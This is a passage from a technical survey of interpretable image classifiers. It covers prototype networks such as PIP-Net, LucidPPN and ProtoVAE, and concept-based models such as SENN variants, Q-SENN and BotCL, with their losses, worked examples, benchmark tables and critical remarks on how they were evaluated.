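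The network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every image to one prototype. A second loss prevents that by requiring each prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of training images:

L_T = −(1/D) Σ_d log( tanh(Σ_b p_bd) + ε )

Here p_bd is the presence of prototype d in image b. If a prototype's presence scores add up to 0.1 over the batch, it contributes about 2.3 to the sum. With a total of 1 it contributes 0.27, and with a total of 3 almost nothing. A common prototype such as sky can therefore appear in many images without increasing the loss, while an unused one increases it sharply.

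These losses make suns and dogs less likely to share a prototype but don't rule it out. The alignment loss compares a patch only with an altered copy of itself. If every sun and every dog activated the same prototype in both versions, their patches would add nothing to the alignment loss.

After ten epochs of pretraining, PIP-Net trains for another 60 epochs with class labels and both losses. During this stage it replaces each class score v with log(v² + 1), which favours small weights. Lowering an irrelevant class's score from 2 to 1 reduces the transformed score by 0.92, whereas raising the correct class's score from 10 to 11 increases it by 0.19. Many weights fall to zero, and the bird network with a ConvNeXt backbone ends up with 495 prototypes. About ten of these appear in a typical photograph, and only four count towards the predicted species.

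Since the weights can't be negative, the explanation adds up only the prototypes that are present. If no relevant prototype is present, all class scores are close to zero and PIP-Net can abstain. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a network for cats and dogs, choosing thresholds that accepted 95% of cat and dog photographs. The network wrongly accepted 12.9% of bird photographs and 0.9% of car photographs. But it can't use the absence of a prototype as evidence. To recognise pictures with neither a sun nor a dog, it needs something else visible in them. PIP-Net also doesn't count how often a prototype appears.

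To measure purity on birds, Nauta and colleagues took each prototype's ten best-matching patches and checked how many contained the centre of the same labelled body part:

| Network | Accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 0.36 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 0.93 |

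The earlier networks used ResNet backbones, so it is fairer to compare them with the ResNet version of PIP-Net, which had a purity of 0.65. Changing the backbone increased purity more than all the other differences between PIP-Net and ProtoPNet combined. Pretraining alone gave a purity of only 0.29 with ResNet-50 and 0.60 with ConvNeXt. Training with class labels therefore also improved the prototypes, although Nauta and colleagues blame class labels for the mixtures in earlier networks. PIP-Net's accuracy of 84.3% is about four points below the 88.4% that Janusz and colleagues later reported for the same type of backbone without prototypes.

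Purity is an automated score, and the paper doesn't test the prototypes on people. A prototype for "anything bright blue" would have low purity even though people would easily understand it. A prototype represented by ten patches of red wings would have perfect purity, but the patches wouldn't show whether the colour or the outline matters.

### Separating colour from shape

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) introduced a network that processes colour separately from shape and texture. One branch receives a grey copy of the photograph and learns shape and texture. The other receives a very small version of the photograph and processes each pixel independently, so it detects the colour at each place but not the outlines. Each branch computes a map for every combination of species and body part. The network multiplies the two maps, keeps the highest value for each body part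 and averages these values to get the species' score.

A brown wing might score 0.9 for the shape and texture of a cardinal's wing but 0.2 for its colour. The product is 0.18, and the user can see that the colour caused the poor match. LucidPPN also shows where on the bird each prototype belongs. Another network, PDiscoNet, divides the training photographs into parts using only class labels. LucidPPN then trains the first prototype of every species on the same part, the second on another part, and so on. This lets the user compare two species wing with wing and head with head.

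An extra loss trains the grey branch to classify as well as it can by itself. On birds, the grey branch alone reached 80.4% accuracy, and adding colour raised this to 81.8%. Colour made no difference on cars, because the same car model comes in many colours. With 12 parts per class, LucidPPN was less accurate than PIP-Net on birds (81.5% against 84.3%) and dog breeds (79.4% against 80.8%), but more accurate on cars (91.6% against 88.2%) and flowers (95.0% against 91.8%).

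Pach and colleagues also changed the hues of the bird photographs without changing their brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, so its prototypes depended heavily on colour despite their high purity. LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%. Its grey branch stayed at 80.3% because its input didn't change.

In a user study of sixty people, half saw explanations from LucidPPN and half from PIP-Net. They were shown explanations for the two most probable species and had to identify the network's choice. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.044). LucidPPN also arranges its prototypes by body part, so separating colour may not account for the whole gain. The separation is also incomplete, because a grey photograph still shows whether a wing is light or dark, and the grey branch mixes shape with texture.

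### Removing unwanted prototypes

A prototype can also be clear but unwanted, such as a patch of sky. In ProtoPDebug, a method by Bontempelli and colleagues, a person marks prototypes as "forbidden" or "valid", and the network then trains further with a loss based on these marks. The person can mark prototypes quickly, but the further training is slow. The loss is also a soft constraint, so the network can keep using a forbidden prototype.

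Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining by preparing a large set of nearly equally accurate networks in advance. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set. The networks share a backbone and prototypes and differ only in their final weights, and each prototype counts only towards its own class. Let w* be the weights with the lowest loss, ℓ*. For nearby weights w, the loss is approximately

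ℓ* + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around w*. To remove a prototype, the method looks for weights inside the ellipsoid that give this prototype a weight of exactly 0. If there are none, it reports that the removal would cost too much.

Suppose two prototypes have best weights of 2 and 1, and H has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to 0 raises the loss by 2. If the second weight also rises from 1 to 2.6, the loss rises by only 0.72. If the loss may rise by at most 1, the first prototype can therefore be removed only if the second weight increases. In a real network, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

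To test the method, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species and trained a ProtoPNet that came to rely on them. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused on a square. The participants removed 81 prototypes on average and took 34 minutes. The table shows how long different methods needed to compute the same removals, and the change in accuracy in percentage points:

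| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to 0 | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Retrain the last layer with a penalty | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Rashomon set | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average accuracy but the least predictable results. The study shows that people without special training can find and remove obvious faults, but not that they understood the remaining prototypes any better.

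The warning about harmful removals proved useful in a network for skin lesions. Donnelly and colleagues removed 9 of its 21 prototypes, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The method blocked the removal of a tenth prototype that also looked wrong. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The method limits only an approximation of the training loss, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new images.

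### Replacing or splitting prototypes

Removing a bad prototype doesn't supply a better one. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) presents R3, a method that learns from people's ratings what a good prototype looks like. Online workers rated 700 photograph-prototype pairs from 1 to 5, mainly by how well the highlighted area covered the bird, with six workers rating each pair. A second network, the reward model, learned from 500 of the pairs to predict which of two highlighted areas people would prefer. It was right about 90% of the time on new comparisons.

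R3 then corrects a trained ProtoPNet in three steps:

1. It moves weak prototypes towards patches with high predicted ratings, by maximising the sum of r/(100d² + 1) over the training images of the class. Here r is the predicted rating and d is the distance to the nearest patch.
2. It replaces very poor prototypes and duplicates with randomly chosen patches that pass a rating threshold.
3. It retrains the whole network, because the changed prototypes no longer fit the features and final weights.

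With a ResNet-34 backbone, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 58.1% after the first two steps and recovered to 80.2% after the third. Five of the six bird networks ended up more accurate than before, and the sixth lost 0.3 percentage points.

The improvement in the prototypes is less certain. The average predicted rating rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but R3 selects prototypes for high predicted ratings. A more independent measure, the share of a prototype's response that falls on the bird, rose from 73% to 87%. Both scores are automated, and neither would detect a prototype that matches a wing in one photograph and a head in the next. Li and colleagues also found that several highly rated prototypes could still converge on the same part. They add that people may give low ratings to a texture that looks meaningless but is useful for classification.

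*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a method for splitting mixed prototypes. It starts from a trained PIP-Net and looks for prototypes whose best-matching patches form two distinct groups, such as heads and wings. A user confirms that the prototype is mixed and labels its patches A, B or "something else". The method then copies the prototype and trains one copy on the A patches and the other on the B patches, while keeping the backbone fixed. It also trains both copies not to match a third set of patches, taken from matches with other prototypes.

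Fifty-four people tested the method, 18 on each of three datasets. Each person judged the ten prototypes that seemed most mixed:

| Dataset | Judged mixed | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement on labels | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

Each participant made about 95 to 120 decisions for ten prototypes. This is a modest effort, but it would become considerable for a full network with hundreds of prototypes. The low agreement on cats and dogs may mean that some of those prototypes mixed more than two things. The participants clearly preferred the results, but they were judging splits based on their own labels and had no alternative to compare them with.

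The automated evidence is narrower. On birds, purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%, but the purity figures cover only the ten selected prototypes. Michalski and colleagues list them beside averages over all prototypes in other networks, which makes the method look better than the comparison justifies. On artificial images of birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so repairing a whole network could reduce accuracy more than repairing ten prototypes.

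### Prototypes with named concepts

People can also name the concepts before training, as in concept bottleneck models, but a concept labeled "striped" might actually respond to a background that often appears with stripes. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) attaches pictures to the named concepts so that people can check for such errors.

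Their network first cuts an image into parts, such as the hair and nose in a photograph of a face. It compares each part with the stored prototypes and computes a probability q_j that prototype j is the best match. Each prototype also has a probability π_jc for every concept c. The probability that the part has concept c is

Σ_j q_j π_jc

Suppose a patch of hair matches one prototype with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the prototypes' probabilities for "blond" are 0.95 and 0.10. The weighted average is 0.865, so the network marks the hair as blond. It then predicts the final answer from yes-or-no concepts like this one.

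A table shows the user each prototype's picture next to its concepts. One row shows an object with the concepts "small", "cyan", "sphere" and "metal". The user can look up all the prototypes with the concept "blue" to see what the network has learned it to be. A decoder draws the pictures, as in the digit network of 2018, but halfway through training the method replaces them with the most similar parts of real images. The network also computes each prototype's features from its picture, so a prototype can't contain information that the picture lacks.

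If a row is wrong, the user can delete it or correct its concepts. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this on pairs of coloured digits after deliberately mislabelling some of the training data, with 30% of the 3s labelled as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concepts raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

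With correct labels, the network identified the digits as accurately as a concept bottleneck model, at 99.2%. On photographs of faces, its accuracy was 78.5% on the concepts and 83.0% on the final task, compared with 81.3% and 84.0% for the bottleneck model. The larger drawback is having to label the concepts in the training images, although Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that a model trained on images and text could supply the labels. They judged for themselves that the pictures matched the concepts, and the paper reports no user study.

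The table also leaves part of the red-wing problem unsolved. It shows which concepts the network infers from a match, but not which visual property caused the match. The prototypes for "brown hair" show different hairstyles, which suggests that style doesn't matter for this concept, but the user has to work that out by comparing the pictures.

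## Making SENN's concepts consistent across images and domains, 2022 to 2024

Labelling concepts in thousands of images takes a lot of work, so several groups kept SENN's approach of learning concepts without labels and tried to make the results more dependable. They first had to get SENN to run on larger photographs, which was difficult because its decoder must reconstruct the whole image and its stability penalty requires the derivative of every concept with respect to every pixel value. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) report in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* that the original SENN could not run on their bird and driving photographs.

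M-SENN, a modified version of SENN, computes both the concept activations and the relevance scores from the features of one shared backbone. The penalty then needs derivatives only with respect to those features, which shrinks the table of derivatives for a bird photograph to 1.4% of its former size. However, this penalty is less restrictive, since it doesn't limit how sharply the backbone's features change when the pixels change slightly. M-SENN also replaces the decoder with a discriminator, a small network that receives an image's concept activations and a set of backbone features and predicts whether both come from the same image. The concepts therefore need to preserve only enough information to recognise the image, not enough to redraw it.

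### Contrastive learning in C-SENN

M-SENN's concepts were still hard to interpret on driving photographs. In *C-SENN*, the same researchers replaced the discriminator with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related images similar features and unrelated images different ones. They used BDD-OIA, a dataset with 16,802 training photographs taken from cars. The labels give the actions open to the driver (going forward, stopping, turning right and turning left).

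C-SENN keeps SENN's classification error and stability penalty and adds two terms. Let c_i be the concept activations of image i, and P_i the set of other images with the same label. The supervised contrastive loss is

L_SCL = −(1/|P_i|) Σ_{p∈P_i} log( exp(c_i·c_p/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(c_i·c_a/τ) )

where τ is a fixed number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when images with the same label activate similar concepts.

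The other term, known as Barlow Twins, compares each photograph with a masked copy. An object detector finds the cars, signs and other objects, and noise replaces everything else. If R_jk measures how closely concept j in the originals agrees with concept k in the masked copies, the loss is

L_BT = Σ_j (1 − R_jj)² + λ Σ_{j≠k} R_jk²

The first sum is zero if masking leaves every concept unchanged. The second penalises concepts that duplicate each other. With two concepts and the paper's value of λ = 0.1, this penalty is 0.2 if the concepts are exact copies and zero if they are unrelated.

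C-SENN reached an average F1 score of 0.618 over the four actions, compared with 0.539 for M-SENN and 0.367 for an ordinary network. (F1 combines the share of predicted actions that are correct with the share of correct actions that the network finds.) A concept bottleneck model trained on the dataset's 21 labelled concepts scored 0.610, so C-SENN did slightly better without those labels.

Of SENN's three requirements, C-SENN clearly improves diversity, since its 21 concepts had little correlation with one another. The evidence for better grounding comes from heat maps, which showed one concept responding to the right side of objects and another to their base. The concepts also had little correlation with the 21 human labels. The paper suggests that they could offer new insights, but people might equally fail to recognise them. It reports no test with users. Fidelity may have suffered, because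 the supervised contrastive loss rewards the network for discarding differences between images with the same label.

Low correlation doesn't determine what each concept means either, because both new terms still allow the rotation that mixed slant with thickness. The rotation doesn't change any product c_i·c_p or, if the concepts have equal variance, the Barlow Twins loss.

### Five features per class in Q-SENN

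SENN's relevance scores can take any value and change with every image. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, allow only three relationships between a feature and a class: positive, negative or neutral. The relationships are the same for every image, and each class has about five that are not neutral. Training takes these steps:

1. Train an ordinary network with an extra loss that discourages features from responding to the same region, then select 50 of its features.
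2. Compute a final layer of weights between the 50 features and the classes.
3. Keep the largest weights in absolute value, five times as many as there are classes, and set the rest to 0.
4. Replace each remaining weight with α or −α, where α is their average size.
5. Fix these weights and train the features further. Repeat from step 2, for four rounds in all.

Suppose the weights are 0.9, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.05, and only three may stay nonzero. Then α = (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6, and the new weights are 0.6, −0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0.

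This rounding, called quantisation, discourages features that detect a single class. If a feature has a weight of 0.9 for one warbler and 0.1 for another, the network can use it to tell them apart. If the weight is 0.6 for both, a stronger activation raises both scores equally, so the network needs other features to tell the birds apart. With 200 species and 50 features, each feature counts towards 20 species on average.

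Norrenbrock and colleagues measure fidelity by accuracy. Their diversity score is 100% if a class's five strongest features respond to entirely different places and 20% if they all respond to the same places. They measure grounding by "alignment", which compares a feature's activation on birds with and without a labelled attribute, such as a red wing, and by "dependence", which is the share of a prediction that comes from its strongest feature. Dependence would be 20% for five equally strong features. They also test robustness with TravelingBirds, where the background indicates the species in training but not in the test. The SLDD-Model in the table is their earlier network, which also has about five features per class but doesn't quantise the weights.

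| Network (ResNet-50) | Birds | TravelingBirds | Diversity | Alignment | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.7% | 39.4% | 51.6% | 1.0 | 10.4% |
| SLDD-Model | 85.7% | 64.1% | 67.2% | 1.9 | 46.9% |
| Q-SENN | 85.9% | 67.3% | 78.1% | 2.2 | 30.0% |
| Q-SENN without quantisation | 85.4% | 70.0% | 64.4% | 3.1 | 46.8% |
| Q-SENN without repetition | 85.9% | 63.9% | 70.9% | 1.7 | 29.2% |

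Q-SENN improves on the SLDD-Model in every column, and it scored 74.3% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. The last two rows show that quantisation increases diversity and reduces dependence on one feature, but lowers alignment with the bird attributes from 3.1 to 2.2. This complicates the claim about grounding, because the gain in alignment comes from repeating the steps.

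The features still have no names. To propose some, Norrenbrock and colleagues use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to find which descriptions fit the images that activate a feature. By their own measure of alignment, the attribute that CLIP ranks first is on average only the 43rd best match among the dataset's 312. CLIP does better when it is limited to one type of attribute, such as wing colours, where its top-ranked attribute places 2.7 on average, compared with 7.3 for a random one. They add that measuring interpretability will require experiments with people.

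### BotCL

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents BotCL, a network that learns a vector for each concept and uses it to search the image for regions where the concept appears. The concept's activation is close to 1 if the network finds such a region and close to 0 if it doesn't. One layer of fixed weights turns the activations into class scores.

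BotCL's contrastive loss rescales each image's concept activations to between −1 and 1, then takes the dot product q of two images' activations. The loss is −log σ(q) if the images belong to the same class and −log(1 − σ(q)) if they don't, where σ(q) = 1/(1 + e^(−q)). For example, if there are two concepts and both images have the first but lack the second, then q = 2. The loss is then 0.13 for images of the same class and 2.13 for images of different classes. Other terms make each concept's regions similar across images and different concepts' regions dissimilar.

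BotCL's accuracy on birds was 74.0%, compared with 64.2% for SENN and 72.5% for ProtoPNet. When Wang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a reconstruction loss like SENN's, accuracy fell to 69.3%. They argue that objects can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a short list of concepts can't contain enough information to redraw it. On MNIST, where strokes have predictable positions, the reconstruction loss gave slightly higher accuracy than the contrastive loss (98.3% against 98.0%).

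In the user study, 20 people looked at each digit concept and 30 at each bird concept, and chose phrases to describe the highlighted regions. They found a suitable phrase in 82.5% of answers for digits and 87.4% for birds, compared with 12.2% and 21.2% for random scribbles. Two people chose exactly the same phrase for a bird concept 53.0% of the time, close to the 59.5% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand. The study didn't include SENN's concepts, so it doesn't measure how much BotCL improved on them.

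### One set of concepts for two domains

A concept learned from photographs may not work for drawings. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, therefore train a network on two domains, which are collections that show the same classes in different styles. The source domain supplies many labelled images and the target domain only about three per class. The network computes its prediction in five steps:

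1. The concept network F turns the image into one activation per concept. A decoder redraws the image from the activations, and a small penalty pushes them towards 0.
2. The relevance network H, which is about the same size as F, computes a relevance score for each concept.
3. The aggregation network A multiplies each activation by its relevance score and turns the products into class scores with two layers.
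4. The concept selection network T computes a second set of class scores from the activations alone.
5. The network adds the two sets: ŷ = ω₁A(F(x) ⊙ H(x)) + ω₂T(F(x)), where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Both weights are 0.5 for digits. For objects, ω₁ is 0.8 and ω₂ is 0.2.

The concept selection network encourages F to learn concepts that predict the class by themselves. Despite its name, it doesn't remove any concepts. The explanation is less complete than SENN's plain sum because the two layers of A can mix the concepts, and T's part of the prediction doesn't depend on the relevance scores.

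The contrastive loss uses altered copies of each image, for example with a different crop or different colours:

L_ssl = −log( exp(s(e, e⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(e, e⁻)/τ) )

Here s measures similarity, e contains the concept activations of an image, e⁺ contains those of an altered copy of that image, and e⁻ contains those of altered copies of other images. A photograph of a clock and its recoloured copy should activate the same concepts. A separate term, L_fid, makes images of the same class in the same domain activate similar concepts.

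### A prototype for each class

Neither of these terms directly links a photograph of a clock to a drawing of one. Sinha and colleagues do this with a prototype for each class, which they update after every training step. If S_s is a small set of source images of the class and S_t a set of target images, the new prototype is

C = μ · (average of F(x) over S_s) + (1 − μ) · (average of F(x) over S_t)

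They use five source images and one target image per class. Suppose the class is "alarm clock", there are two concepts, "round face" and "flat screen", and μ is 0.7. The five photographs have average activations of 0.8 and 0.1, and the one drawing has 0.4 and 0.3. The new prototype is

(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3) = (0.68, 0.16)

The grounding loss, L_grnd, is the mean squared difference between an image's activations and the prototype of its class. It is 0.049 for the drawing and 0.009 for a photograph with the average activations, so training pulls the drawing harder. The complete loss is

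L_CE + β(L_ssl + λ₁L_grnd + λ₂L_fid)

where L_CE contains the classification and reconstruction errors, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1.

This prototype is an average of activations that doesn't correspond to any image, and users never see it. The method explains a concept by showing the five training images that represent it best, much as SENN does. Grounding here means tying two domains together, a weaker aim than SENN's grounding requirement. The number of concepts equals the number of classes, so the model could satisfy the loss by learning a detector for each class. Q-SENN's shared features and equal weights are meant to prevent this.

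### Consistency as overlap

Sinha and colleagues measure whether images of the same class activate the same concepts. They call this "concept fidelity", though it differs from SENN's fidelity requirement. If C₁ and C₂ are the sets of concepts found in two images,

consistency = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

Suppose one alarm clock activates "round face", "hands" and "metal", and another activates "round face", "hands", "red" and "bells". They share two of the five concepts activated in total, so their consistency is 0.4. The definition gives no activation threshold for counting a concept, although the score depends on it.

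The table shows average consistency in five target domains. USPS contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Art comes from Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, and Sketch comes from DomainNet, which has 126 classes.

| Target domain | SENN | New architecture alone | With class prototypes | With contrastive loss too | BotCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
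| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| USPS | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Art | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Sketch | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The original table lists Art under DomainNet and Sketch under Office-Home. Neither dataset contains the domain listed under it, so the headings appear to be swapped. The conference version by Sinha and colleagues has the same headings.

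Consistency rose well above SENN's in every domain, and adding the contrastive loss to the prototypes made almost no difference. But the training loss directly rewards consistency through both L_grnd and L_fid, and the two terms were not tested separately. The advantage over BotCL is also very small. In the 13 target domains, the full method scored higher in six, BotCL scored higher in three, and they tied in four. The largest difference was 0.02.

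A network can also score high on consistency while classifying poorly. With SVHN as the target, the full method's consistency was 0.89, but it classified only 20% to 23% of the house numbers correctly. BotCL's consistency on MNIST was 0.93, with accuracies of 17% and 38%. Consistency compares only images of the same class, so a network that activated the same concepts for every digit would get a perfect 1. Comparing images from different classes as well would show whether the concepts differ between digits.

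### Accuracy in the target domain

The full method was more accurate than an ordinary network in 21 of 27 transfers, less accurate in five and equal in one. From Art to Clipart it scored 58.7%, compared with 52.5% for SENN and 54.0% for the ordinary network. From MNIST to SVHN it scored 23%, compared with SENN's 11%, but this is still poor because guessing among ten digits gets 10%. From Sketch to Painting it scored 59.1%, better than SENN's 56.1% but slightly below the ordinary network's 59.5%.

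Averaging the transfers within each group of datasets shows where the gains came from. VisDA contains photographs and computer-rendered images of 12 classes, mostly vehicles.

| Version | Digits | VisDA | DomainNet | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.3% | 64.6% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| SENN | 48.7% | 64.4% | 58.3% | 65.6% |
| New architecture alone | 48.7% | 64.4% | 58.3% | 66.1% |
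| With class prototypes | 57.3% | 65.4% | 59.9% | 65.6% |
| With contrastive loss too | 58.3% | 67.9% | 60.7% | 67.3% |

The new architecture alone added almost nothing to accuracy. The prototypes produced most of the gain on digits, including all of it from MNIST to SVHN, and about two-thirds of the gain on DomainNet. On VisDA, most of the gain came with the contrastive loss. Sinha and colleagues write that the prototypes helped in almost all cases, but on Office-Home they lowered accuracy in seven of the 12 transfers and raised it in four.

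In another appendix experiment on Office-Home, setting λ₁ to 0 removed the prototypes but kept the contrastive loss. The average was then 66.1%, the same as with neither, so it improved only when both were used. The combination also did best on Art to Clipart, with 52.5% for the architecture alone, 55.2% with prototypes, 53.3% with the contrastive loss and 58.7% with both. Stronger grounding (λ₁ = 1) put images almost exactly on their class prototypes and lowered the average to 64.6%.

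Methods designed only for transfer do much better. Yu and Lin (2023) report 67.3% from Art to Clipart and 73.5% from Sketch to Painting in *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Source Label Adaptation*, the paper the test setting comes from. Their method also learns from unlabelled target images, so the gap cannot be attributed to explainability alone.

### Baselines that agree to the decimal

The comparison with other self-explaining networks is less reliable than these tables suggest. Sinha and colleagues' figures for the ordinary network on Office-Home and DomainNet match those of Yu and Lin exactly in all 19 transfers, which could simply mean that they copied a published baseline. But their reimplementation of Sawada and Namamura's network has the same 19 figures, and it also matches the ordinary network on all six digit transfers. Different networks trained separately would hardly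 ever agree so closely.

Sinha and colleagues credit the discriminator in Sawada and Nakamura's network for its top scores from Real to Art and from Sketch to Painting, although the ordinary network has the same scores without a discriminator. SENN and DiSENN, its variant with a variational autoencoder, also have identical results on all the digit transfers. Increasing the number of concepts in the full method from 65 to 256 or 512 left all 12 Office-Home results unchanged to the decimal. Sinha and colleagues take this to mean that a few concepts hold all the relevant information, but even retraining the same network usually changes accuracy slightly.

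From USPS to MNIST, BotCL scored 17%, while SENN scored 73%. Sinha and colleagues had to adapt BotCL's network for the digits, so its low score may reflect the adaptation more than BotCL itself.

### Correct concepts and understandable ones

Concepts can change meaning in a new domain even when accuracy improves there. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, checked for this by comparing predicted concepts with human labels in the target domain. Their source images also have concept labels, which Sinha and colleagues' method doesn't need. In one test, 200 bird species appeared against different backgrounds in the two domains. The new method, CUDA, classified 75.9% of the target birds correctly, compared with 63.9% for a concept bottleneck model, but their concept accuracies were much closer, at 95.2% and 93.5%.

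Xu and colleagues also argue against making concepts match exactly across domains. If 19% of the source birds are mainly brown but only 17% of the target birds are, forcing the two shares to be equal makes some concept predictions wrong. CUDA trains its concepts so that an image's domain is hard to identify from them, but stops rewarding further similarity beyond a set limit. The same objection applies to using a single prototype per class. A pencil sketch of an apple should not activate "red", yet the grounding loss pulls its activations towards those of red apples in photographs, so lower consistency would be more accurate in this case.

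Sinha and colleagues interpreted their concepts by inspecting example images, but did not test whether people understand the concepts. On Office-Home, they described Concept 44 as round faces, shared by alarm clocks and rotary telephones in both domains, and Concept 29 as flat screens. These names are plausible and suggest that at least some concepts are more than class detectors. The name for Concept 6 on VisDA is less certain. The version of the paper with the appendix describes it as things with wings, "namely airplanes and oddly shaped cars", while the caption in the conference version mentions only the aeroplanes.

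## Prototypes from generative models, clustering and codebooks, 2022 to 2026

Users never see Sinha and colleagues' class prototypes, and Li and colleagues' decoder worked poorly on photographs. Later methods are designed to keep prototypes both visible and close to the data. Some train a decoder that works better on points between training images, and others take prototypes from clusters of features computed by a trained network.

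### ProtoVAE

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, set three requirements for a self-explaining model:

- **Transparency.** The model predicts from its concepts without a complex black box, and people can view the concepts in the form of inputs, such as images.
- **Diversity.** The concepts contain non-overlapping information in latent space.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model is as accurate as the closest ordinary network, similar images get similar explanations, and the explanations reflect what each part of the input really contributed.

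In their view SENN only approximates transparency, because it illustrates its concepts with training images and cannot draw them. Their own network, ProtoVAE, has five or ten prototypes per class, each standing for a whole image, and works as follows:

1. As in a β-VAE, the encoder turns the image into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the network draws a random vector z from this distribution.
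2. The decoder reconstructs the image from z.
3. The network compares z with every prototype, using ProtoPNet's similarity score.
4. One layer of weights turns the similarities into class scores.

The prototypes are points in the same space as z, so the decoder can draw them too. The loss is

L = L_pred + L_orth + L_VAE

L_pred is the classification error. L_orth is the soft penalty on PPᵀ − I, applied to the prototypes of each class after subtracting their average. Differences from an average add up to zero, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. The penalty is lowest when the prototypes spread evenly around the average, which for five prototypes means an angle of about 104 degrees between any two differences.

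The third term adds the reconstruction error to a pull towards the prototypes of the image's own class:

L_VAE = ‖x − x̂‖² + Σ_j w_j KL(N(μ, σ) ‖ N(p_j, I))

KL measures how far the image's distribution is from a round Gaussian centred on prototype p_j, and w_j is that prototype's share of the similarity. If an image of a 7 has a similarity of 3 to one prototype of its class and 1 to another, the two KL terms have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. An ordinary VAE pulls all images towards a single Gaussian centred on zero, which makes the classes hard to separate. ProtoVAE pulls them towards the prototypes, so the decoder is trained on points near the prototypes it will later turn into images.

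Gautam and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network that has the same encoder, and with versions of SENN and ProtoPNet built on that encoder. QuickDraw contains simple drawings of animals and fruit:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | SENN | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 94.7% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 76.3% | 67.8% | 84.6% |
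| QuickDraw | 86.7% | 79.3% | 58.7% | 87.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.3% | 91.5% | 88.6% | 92.2% |

ProtoVAE loses essentially no accuracy here, but its large lead over ProtoPNet is less reliable. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, using a ResNet-34 encoder and giving ProtoPNet prototypes of whole images. ProtoPNet then reached 99.4% on MNIST and beat ProtoVAE on CIFAR-10, by 84.9% to 83.0%.

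On MNIST, removing the orthogonality penalty L_orth from the loss lowered accuracy only to 99.2%, but the prototypes collapsed towards the centre of their class. Removing the term that pulls images towards the prototypes lowered accuracy to 58.8% and made the decoded pictures unreliable. Gautam and colleagues attribute this drop to the missing pull, yet removing both terms gave 98.9%. The harm probably came from using the orthogonality penalty without the pull, since the penalty arranges the prototypes but doesn't bring images to them.

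The decoded digits are easy to read. Some prototypes of a 2 have a flat bottom line and others a rounded one. House-number photographs often include neighbouring digits, but the decoded prototypes show only the digit that belongs to the class. Projecting prototypes onto training photographs could not guarantee this.

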